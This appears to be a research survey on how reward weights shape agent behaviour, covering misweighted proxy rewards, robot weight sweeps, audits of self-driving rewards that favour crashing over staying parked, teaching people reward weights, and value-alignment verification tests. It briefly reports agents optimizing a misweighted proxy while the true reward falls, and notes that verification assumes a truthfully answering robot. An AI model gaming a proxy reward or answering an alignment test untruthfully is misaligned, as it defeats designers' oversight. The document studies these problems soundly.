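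Pan and colleagues call the sudden falls "phase transitions". They plot them against the number of parameters in the agent's neural network, which they increase by a factor of 100 to 10,000 while keeping the proxy fixed. A larger network can come closer to the proxy's optimum, so the agent's policy changes even though the weights don't. In a flip, by contrast, the planner is always perfect and the weights change. As in the experiments on optimization pressure, perfect optimization would do no harm if the misweighted proxy lay in the same region as the true reward.

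The three harmless cases out of four are only weak evidence that regions are often wide, because each case uses a single wrong weight and doesn't show how much further that weight could have moved without doing harm. Whether a wrong weight does harm also depends on how the agent becomes more capable. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm under the misweighted reward, but longer training did. With longer training, both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising.

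### Sweeping a weight in robot training

To see the effect of the weights themselves, we need experiments that vary them. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, trained simulated robots on the reward

R = (1 − w) R_task + w R_auxiliary,

where the auxiliary part discourages jerky or strenuous movement. They set w to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with three training runs for each setting. They also compared two ways of training. In the first, the robot learns from the full reward from the start. In the second, it learns from the task reward alone until its progress levels off, and then w rises gradually to its target. These are the success rates on four tasks for a robot arm, such as pulling a cube with a tool:

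| Training | w = 0.25 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward from the start | 62.1% | near 0% |
| Task first, then full reward | 97.6% | near 0% |

Both methods end up maximizing the same reward, so they have the same optimal policies, and the difference at w = 0.25 must come from training. The average reward was 0.282 with the first method and 0.349 with the second, so the robots that learned from the full reward from the start had missed better policies. A designer who saw only the first row might wrongly conclude that a weight of 0.25 makes the robot give up on the task too often.

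At w = 0.75 the two methods agree, and the cause of the failure is harder to identify. In a hypothetical case where completing a task earned 1 for the task and 0.5 for smoothness, while keeping still earned 0 and 1, the two behaviors would tie at w = 2/3. Keeping still would then be optimal at 0.75, and better training would not make a reward-maximizing robot do the task. With the real rewards, though, the failure could be another failure of training. A designer could check by taking a robot that does the task, perhaps one trained with a lower w, and comparing its return at w = 0.75 with that of a robot that keeps still. If the robot that does the task has the higher return, the failure comes from training.

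Some other results suggest that the reward itself can favor inactivity. In a few environments, the two-stage method gave a lower total reward than ordinary training. According to Freitag and colleagues, this happened mostly where the agents earned little task reward and collected the auxiliary reward without learning the task. In those environments, the less useful of the two behaviors that training found earned the higher total reward.

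### Sweeping weights without retraining

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* avoids part of this problem by leaving the trained policy alone and using a weighted sum only to adjust the paths it proposes. The adjustment is still imperfect, as we saw when the best weight changed with the step size. A small example in the same paper comes closer to a map of regions. The priorities for a path are, in order, to avoid walls, to avoid lawns and to be short. The researchers tried 20 pairs of weights on walls and lawns, and only five avoided the walls in all 200 episodes. The pair (30, 3) was safe, but when the lawn weight was raised to 10, the path entered a wall by more than a centimetre in 189 episodes.

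The wall has the larger weight in both pairs, but the ratio of wall weight to lawn weight is 10 in the safe pair and 3 in the other. The paper also plots paths with the lawn weight fixed at 1. The path went through a wall at wall weights of 0.3, 1 and 3, and around it at 10 and 30. These results are consistent with a boundary between ratios of 3 and 10, although path length is a third term in the sum and could shift the boundary.

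The same paper tests a simulated delivery robot on 60 trips between 9 and 66 metres long. The robot must avoid steps it can't climb and, as a lower priority, stay off lawns. The researchers tried 12 settings of a weighted sum on a few of the trips and ran the best three on all 60. With these three, the robot drove over an average of 6.3 to 6.8 metres of lawn per trip. With a method that enforces the priorities directly, it averaged 2.6 metres of lawn but drove about nine metres further per trip.

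The paper's explanation is that a long trip can accumulate a much larger lawn penalty than a short one. Suppose the penalty is 30 for a step and 1 for each metre of lawn. The robot goes around the step if the detour crosses 20 metres of lawn, but if the detour crosses 40, it heads for the step and gets stuck. A finite weight can enforce a strict ranking on any single map, but a weight large enough for one map may be too small for another.

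### A small change to one of three rewards

To support the theorems about ties, Xu experimented with a much larger model, which has 72 billion parameters and works with text and images. The training prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), and a separate reward model scored the answers in each class.

The first two runs used the same prompts in the same proportions and differed only by a slight modification to the safety reward model, but the results shifted widely across a range of safety and human-values benchmarks. A third run used the same reward models as the first but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to label as either unsafe or normal, which also changed the benchmark results considerably.

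A flip would explain these results, and Xu considers them strong evidence that the policy is brittle, but there are reasons to be more cautious. Xu doesn't report how much the safety reward changed, and a seemingly small change to a reward model's design could alter the scores of many answers by a lot. Xu also acknowledges that training noise commonly makes results vary from run to run, but reports no repeated runs of the same setup with different random seeds. A second training framework gave comparable results, so noise is less likely to explain the whole shift, but we still don't know how much two runs of the same setup would have differed.

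Even without noise, we can't tell from two runs whether behavior jumped or changed steeply but continuously in between. The third run is even less of a test of reward weights because it didn't change any reward. Xu interprets this as the training data affecting how the model combines its three rewards into one "effective reward". Xu calls the evidence from another team's experiments, which removed entire datasets, only suggestive because nobody knows how much the removal changed the effective reward. We don't know how much the 200 prompts changed it either.

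A stronger experiment would measure each change in the reward on a fixed set of answers and train several copies of the model for each of several sizes of change. It would then check whether behavior jumps between sizes by more than it varies among copies trained with the same reward. This would be expensive with a model of this size.

Xu also discusses a reward that Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck used to train a language model to answer mathematics questions at a requested length. A correct answer earns 1, and each token (a word or piece of a word) above or below the requested length subtracts 0.0003. An answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens therefore loses 0.3, so writing 1,000 tokens too many increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. The penalty can thus do more than break ties between equally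 correct answers, which is how Xu describes its role.

### Auditing the rewards of self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this kind of arithmetic to published rewards for training self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten of them closely. For each reward, they estimated the return of three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one where the car stays parked.

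Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it out to a certain crash. Nine of the ten reward functions could be compared with this preference, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven is for driving through a roundabout. At each step, a tenth of a second, it adds the car's speed in metres per second and subtracts 0.1. It also subtracts 1 for leaving the lane and 10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car driving at 5 metres per second collects 625 for speed before it crashes halfway, for a total return of 601.5. A car that stays parked until the time limit gets −50.

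The car incurs the collision penalty at most once but collects the speed reward 125 times, so comparing 10 for a collision with 0.1 for a step may lead a reader to overestimate how strongly the reward function discourages crashing. Crashing would do no better than staying parked only if the penalty were at least 661.5, about 66 times its actual value.

### One reward, worked through

The other two rewards do rank the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. One of them is for turning at an intersection. The car loses 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and earns 1 for reaching the goal. A step lasts 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes four seconds, while the parked car waits for the whole time limit of 20 seconds:

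| Trip | Steps | Collisions | Goals | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 | 1 | 0 | −10.1 |
| Parked | 100 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The middle columns are feature counts. If a car succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, its expected return is 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p). This equals the parked car's return when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, so p = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835.

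At this point the car crashes on 16.5% of its trips. The turn is only about 20 metres long, so this is one crash for every 0.11 kilometres driven. Under this reward, any car that crashes less often should drive.

This is a boundary calculation, and its equation, w · (μ(drive) − μ(parked)) = 0, has the same form as the one for the tie between routes A and B. Knox and colleagues start from the published weights and solve for the feature counts at which driving and staying parked tie, whereas we knew the delivery robot's feature counts and solved for the weights.

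We can also turn the equation around and ask which collision penalty a given safety standard requires. With a penalty of c and the other weights unchanged, the crash rate at the tie is 1.8 / (c + 0.9):

| Collision penalty | Crash rate at the tie | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.5% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 11 |
| 18,000 | 0.01% | 200 |

A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it would crash on fewer than one turn in 10,000 would therefore need a penalty of about 18,000, roughly 1,800 times the published value of 10.

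For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that, though one comes from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

The calculation compares only two choices. Like the tie between routes A and C, the tie between them isn't a boundary if a third choice is better than both. A car that could turn slowly and never crash would earn more than either the risky car or the parked one, as long as the turn didn't take too long. Even with a penalty of only 10, a perfect optimizer would choose the slow turn if it were available. The crash rate at the tie matters when even the best available driver sometimes crashes, for instance in bad weather or when parked vehicles hide oncoming traffic, because the reward then determines whether the car should go at all.

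The exact figures also depend on assumptions about speed and distance and on leaving out discounting, but Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same qualitative results.

### What the coefficients left out

In the intersection reward, the penalty for a collision is ten times the reward for reaching the goal. This ratio alone doesn't determine how many crashes are acceptable, because that also depends on the parked car's return, which comes mostly from the time limit. If the limit were 60 seconds instead of 20, with the same three coefficients, the parked car would get −3, and driving would be the better choice up to a crash rate of 35%.

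Overlapping features are another problem. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both cover damage to the car, so neither coefficient alone gives the total penalty for a crash.

The low penalties may partly result from how designers choose them. The teams behind eight of the ten papers described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted a linear reward by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably. A realistic crash penalty can hinder that learning. At the start of training, a car may crash on half of its trips. With a penalty of 18,000, it then earns the most reward by staying parked, so it may never gather the experience it needs to improve. A designer who sees this will be tempted to lower the penalty.

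Knox and colleagues recommend keeping the realistic penalty as the true reward and using a lower one only temporarily, raising it as the car improves. The two-stage training of Freitag and colleagues follows the same principle, and their results at w = 0.25 show how much it can help. If the designer instead lowers the penalty permanently, it stays low for the finished car, which may drive much better than it did when it needed the lower penalty.

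Weights chosen in this way suit the algorithm and the amount of training the designer used while tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train the final agent for longer. In Riverraid, longer training under a misweighted reward was enough to lower the true reward, so behavior that looked acceptable during tuning may not last.

Readers of these papers could rarely have checked the rewards themselves, because the calculation needs the length of a time step and the rules for ending a trip as well as the weights. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending rules. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers.

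## Studies that use region boundaries to explain or test an agent

Someone who has only a list of weights needs calculations like these to find where behavior changes. Another way to explain a robot is to show its behavior in a few situations chosen so that a viewer can work out which side of each boundary the weights are on.

### From a demonstration to a half-space

Suppose a customer knows the delivery robot's four routes but not its weights, and sees it take B. If the robot minimizes its cost, ρ must lie between 0.5 and 2, which is B's optimality region. Watching more trips on the same map won't narrow this range, because the robot takes B for every ρ in it.

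In a process with many states, Brown and Niekum apply the one-step inequalities to the states that the demonstration passes through. If the robot takes action a in state s, then for every other action b,

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s, a) is the feature counts from taking a in s and following the robot's policy afterwards. Each inequality is a half-space. A demonstration visits only some of the states, so it gives only some of the half-spaces, and how many it gives depends on where the robot starts.

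In their six-cell grid, which has two rows of three, the grey cell lies between the top right corner and the end of the run at the top left. A demonstration from the top right shows the robot going around the grey cell, in four moves instead of two. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worthwhile if

w_white (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w_white + γ w_grey + γ² w_white,

which simplifies to w_grey ≤ 2.539 w_white. Both weights are negative, so a grey cell must be at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one. The only other side of the region is w_white ≤ 0, and the demonstration implies that too. The result is a wedge of 21.5°.

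If the robot instead starts in the cell below the grey one, it can reach the end in two moves through either the white corner or the grey cell, and it goes through the corner. A viewer learns only that grey is no better than white, and the two could be equally bad. This leaves a wedge of 45°.

### Choosing a small set of demonstrations

Brown and Niekum's algorithm looks for a few demonstrations that together give every side of the region:

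1. Find the optimal policy and write down its one-step inequalities.
2. Remove the redundant inequalities with linear programs.
3. Simulate a demonstration from each starting state and note which of the remaining inequalities it gives.
4. Pick the demonstration that gives the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

In the six-cell grid, the algorithm picks the start at the top right and stops. In larger problems, always adding the most useful demonstration next may not give the smallest possible set. But by a standard result, a set of any size chosen this way covers at least 63% as many inequalities as the best set of that size.

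An earlier method, by Cakmak and Lopes, instead picks the demonstrations that remove the most volume from the set of possible weights. Brown and Niekum compared the two on 20 random grids with 81 cells and eight features. A program estimated the weights from the chosen demonstrations, each a single action in a single state, and planned with its estimate:

| Method | Demonstrated actions | States with a wrong action | Time |
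|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31% | 9 minutes |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 19% | 2.9 hours |
| Covering the inequalities | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The volume method stops too early, partly because showing two equally good actions in the same state restricts the weights to a surface. The volume is then zero, even though most of the weights may still be unknown.

A learner can infer more from a demonstration by assuming that a teacher chose it with care. In the six-cell grid, a teacher who wanted to show that grey is very bad would have started at the top right, so someone who sees a start below the grey cell can guess that grey is less than 2.539 times as bad as white. This guess would be wrong if nobody had chosen the demonstration with care. Brown and Niekum built a learning algorithm that assumes a teacher chose the demonstrations, and in a simulated ball-sorting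 task it learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard method.

### Teaching people with demonstrations and tests

These programs compare the robot's path with every alternative, but a person may compare it only with the path they expected. A customer who expected route A and sees B learns that ρ is at least 0.5, one who expected C learns that ρ is at most 2, and one who expected B learns very little.

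*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested demonstrations chosen with such expectations in mind. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) report in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* that these demonstrations helped people with ideas taught late in the lesson but made them worse at ideas taught early. The lesson may have moved on too quickly, so Lee and colleagues added tests during it.

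One of their tasks also involves a delivery robot and mud. The robot first takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, so mud is at least as bad as two steps. On another map, where the detour would take four extra steps, it drives through the mud, so mud is at most as bad as four. The true figure is three. The program keeps a collection of weight vectors the learner might believe. After each demonstration or wrong answer, it makes the vectors outside the half-space less likely but doesn't rule them out, since people forget and make mistakes.

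Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and analyzed the results of 204, with 68 in each of three groups. Everyone learned about the delivery robot and about a harder task, in which an agent can pick up a skateboard to travel more cheaply. Colored shapes replaced the mud and other objects so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. They were told the features but not the weights. At the end, they predicted the agent's path on six new maps for each task. The researchers measured the regret of the predicted paths:

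| Group | Lesson | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Demonstrations chosen in advance | 0.42 |
| Partial | Also tests, with the right answer after a mistake | 0.29 |
| Full | Also an extra demonstration and more tests after a mistake | 0.24 |

The full lesson reduced regret by 43% compared with the open one. This was the only statistically significant difference between the groups, and it came mostly from the skateboard task, where regret was 0.33 with the full lesson and 0.62 with the open one. For the delivery robot, average regret across all groups was 0.18. The paper scales the weight vector to length 1, and on that scale 0.18 is less than the penalty for one wasted step.

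All three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so the full group didn't just get a longer lesson. But unlike the open group, it practiced predicting paths, which was also the final task. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of this practice from the benefit of choosing demonstrations to suit the learner.

The lessons did not significantly affect how well people thought they understood the agent, how much they felt each step had helped, or how focused they were. In the skateboard task, the partial group rated its lesson as less usable than the open group did. People's impressions alone would therefore not have shown the improvement.

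### Learning from a robot's mistakes

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) uses similar tasks to test an idea from mathematics teaching, where students seem to remember more if they explain and correct wrong answers. The wrong paths in the study came from common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data. For example, some people had cut through mud that the robot would avoid, as if the penalty for mud were smaller than the penalty for two steps.

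The 39 participants all saw the same demonstrations and test maps. A control group of 14 predicted the robot's path, another 13 predicted it and explained their prediction in writing, and the other 12 saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. Everyone then took a final test, and 30 returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later.

The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct predictions or regret on either test, in how much they felt they had learned, or in how taxing they found the task. The control group did slightly worse on the later test than on the first, while the other two groups did slightly better. Narayan takes this as a sign that explaining and correcting paths helps people remember, but the differences were far from significant (p = 0.59 for correct predictions and 0.23 for regret). With 8 to 12 people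 per group on the later test, only a very large effect would have reached significance. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

The written explanations are more informative because they show whether people reason as the teaching programs assume. Two coders sorted 363 of them. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly weighed the benefits and drawbacks of features, as in one remark about "testing my theory of green's value". The other ten mostly copied earlier demonstrations, restated the goal, described how confident or confused they were, or wrote something else.

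Most people reasoned roughly as assumed, though 40% did not. Those who weighed features also generally predicted better, but they chose this approach themselves, so it may not be why they did better. The instructions had told everyone which features counted, which probably encouraged answers that weighed features.

### Judging paths instead of setting weights

A designer can also use boundaries to learn what a person wants. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* with 31 people, most of them from a university engineering faculty. The participants drew traffic rules for a robot on the map of a simulated factory, 21 rules on average. The program then showed them up to 20 pairs of paths, listing the travel time and broken rules for each, and they picked the better path in each pair. Each choice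 gave a half-space for the weights on the rules, so participants could express their preferences without having to see or set any weights.

All but one participant preferred a rule-breaking alternative at least once. Participants chose the new path in 44% of the comparisons and rejected the original path at some point for 62% of the trips they saw. With the rules strictly applied, the robot's trips took 1.81 times as long as with no rules. After the comparisons, they took 1.55 times as long. The final results also varied less from person to person.

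The time saved is less impressive than it looks, because the program started with the strictest possible weights and could only relax them. The study also had no control group and didn't test whether participants could predict the robot's paths afterwards. The rejected paths are stronger evidence, because they followed the participants' own rules and people often disliked them once they saw the drawbacks. Almost half of the participants wanted to change their rules during the comparisons, and Wilde and colleagues conclude that people found it somewhat hard to imagine how all the rules together would affect the robot.

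Four of the 31 people gave answers that no weight vector could explain. They may have made mistakes or cared about something that wasn't among the features. Others may have done the same without contradicting themselves, so four is a minimum.

### Showing people the reward itself

None of these studies gave people the weights. Narayan says that direct numerical explanations have proved overwhelming for complex policies. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports the closest experiments, which compared many ways of explaining a reward, and its results are more encouraging. Direct information about the reward worked well with few features or many, although complete or nearly complete information increased people's workload. People also had a higher workload and understood less when there were more features. Simplified descriptions of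 the reward were the next best method and reduced the workload.

Understanding an agent's reward is a somewhat different skill from predicting its behavior. In an experiment for the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) compared four measures of how well a person's reward matches an agent's. A statistical analysis found two separate components, one for how similar the features and weights are and one for how similar the policies are. The regions explain how one similarity can be high while the other is low. Someone who thinks the delivery robot's weights are (1, 0.45) when they are (1, 0.55) has the weights almost right but predicts the wrong route.

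Other studies show people the reward broken down by type. At (1, 0.55), such a chart would show penalties of 4 points for time and 3.3 for mud on route A, and 6 for time and 1.1 for mud on route B. Each number is a weight multiplied by a feature count. The planner has already calculated these, so the viewer only has to add them. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), such breakdowns were more helpful than video summaries for judging what agents preferred. In an experiment with 124 people and a simple strategy game, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* found that people's understanding of the agent improved significantly only when they saw both reward bars and a map of what the agent was paying attention to.

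Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives people a map, the features, and the reward weights, then counts how often they predict the right route, both close to a region boundary and far from one.

### Testing another agent's weights

The same half-spaces can also be used to test an agent. In *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), a tester who knows their own weights w wants to find out whether a robot with weights w′ will behave acceptably. The robot is *aligned* with the tester if every policy that is optimal under w′ is also optimal under w, even if the two sets of weights differ.

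The tester first finds the optimal policy for w. For each state, each optimal action a and each suboptimal action b, the test then requires

w′ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0.

After removing the redundant inequalities, the tester can check any number of robots against the same short list, without planning for any of them. If the tester's weights are (1, 1), the delivery robot has to satisfy only two inequalities, which together require 0.5 < ρ < 2. A robot with weights (1, 0.55) passes and one with (1, 0.45) fails.

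The inequalities are strict so that a robot with weights of (1, 0.5) fails, since it might break the tie by taking A.

Brown and colleagues prove that a robot that passes is always aligned in this sense. If all the inequalities hold, no single departure from the tester's policy increases the return under w′, so that policy is optimal for the robot too. Every action that the tester considers suboptimal is then strictly worse for the robot, so the robot never takes it.

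An aligned robot can fail the test, though, if the tester has more than one best action in some state. Suppose the tester's ρ is 0.5, which makes A and B equally good, and the robot's ρ is 1. The robot takes B, which is also optimal for the tester. But the test also requires A to be better than D under the robot's weights, and A's reward is −10 while D's is −9.5, so the robot fails. This can't happen if the tester has a single best action in every state.

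The tester doesn't need to see the weights. The robot can report its rewards in a few states, at most one per feature, and the tester can solve for the weights. Or the tester can ask which of two paths the robot prefers. For the delivery robot, "A or B?" and "B or C?" are enough. Two such questions are also enough in one of Brown and colleagues' examples, where a robot has to reach an exit on an island without entering the water.

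### How far the guarantee goes

The proof assumes that the robot plans perfectly, answers truthfully and uses the same known features as the tester. Trained agents often plan imperfectly. Freitag and colleagues, for example, trained robots on the same reward with two different methods. The two sets of robots had very different success rates, but a test of the weights would have given both the same result.

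No finite number of observations can prove that the robot is aligned if the tester sees only its actions and knows nothing else about how it chooses them. A robot that randomly picks the right action half the time has about one chance in a thousand of picking it ten times in a row. Brown and colleagues therefore tried several rules for choosing which states to check. On random grids, tests that used the weights or preferences between paths were always right. The most accurate test that used only actions took its states from Brown and Niekum's demonstrations and was nearly perfect.

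People usually can't write down their own reward weights, so for a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues built the test from a person's choices between pairs of paths. With simulated people, the best tests made no errors, and one needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. Collecting more than about 50 answers helped little. In a small pilot with real people's choices, the test judged agents correctly 72% of the time.

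A pass also applies only to the environment the tester used. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can be enough to cover every environment with the same states and reward, up to a chosen loss ε, but the tester has to build two special environments and see the robot's entire policy in each. The proof uses the fact that if two rewards differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, planning with one instead of the other never loses more than ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the rewards can differ by at most 0.05 per state, which is much stricter than requiring them to lie in the same region on one map.

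For a known list of maps, the tester can combine the inequalities from all of them. Suppose the delivery company also serves a city that has route E from the earlier example. A tester with weights (1, 1) wants the robot to take B in both cities, so the robot's ρ must now lie between about 0.67 and 2. The robot with weights (1, 0.55) passed on the original map, but it fails the combined test because it would take E in the new city.
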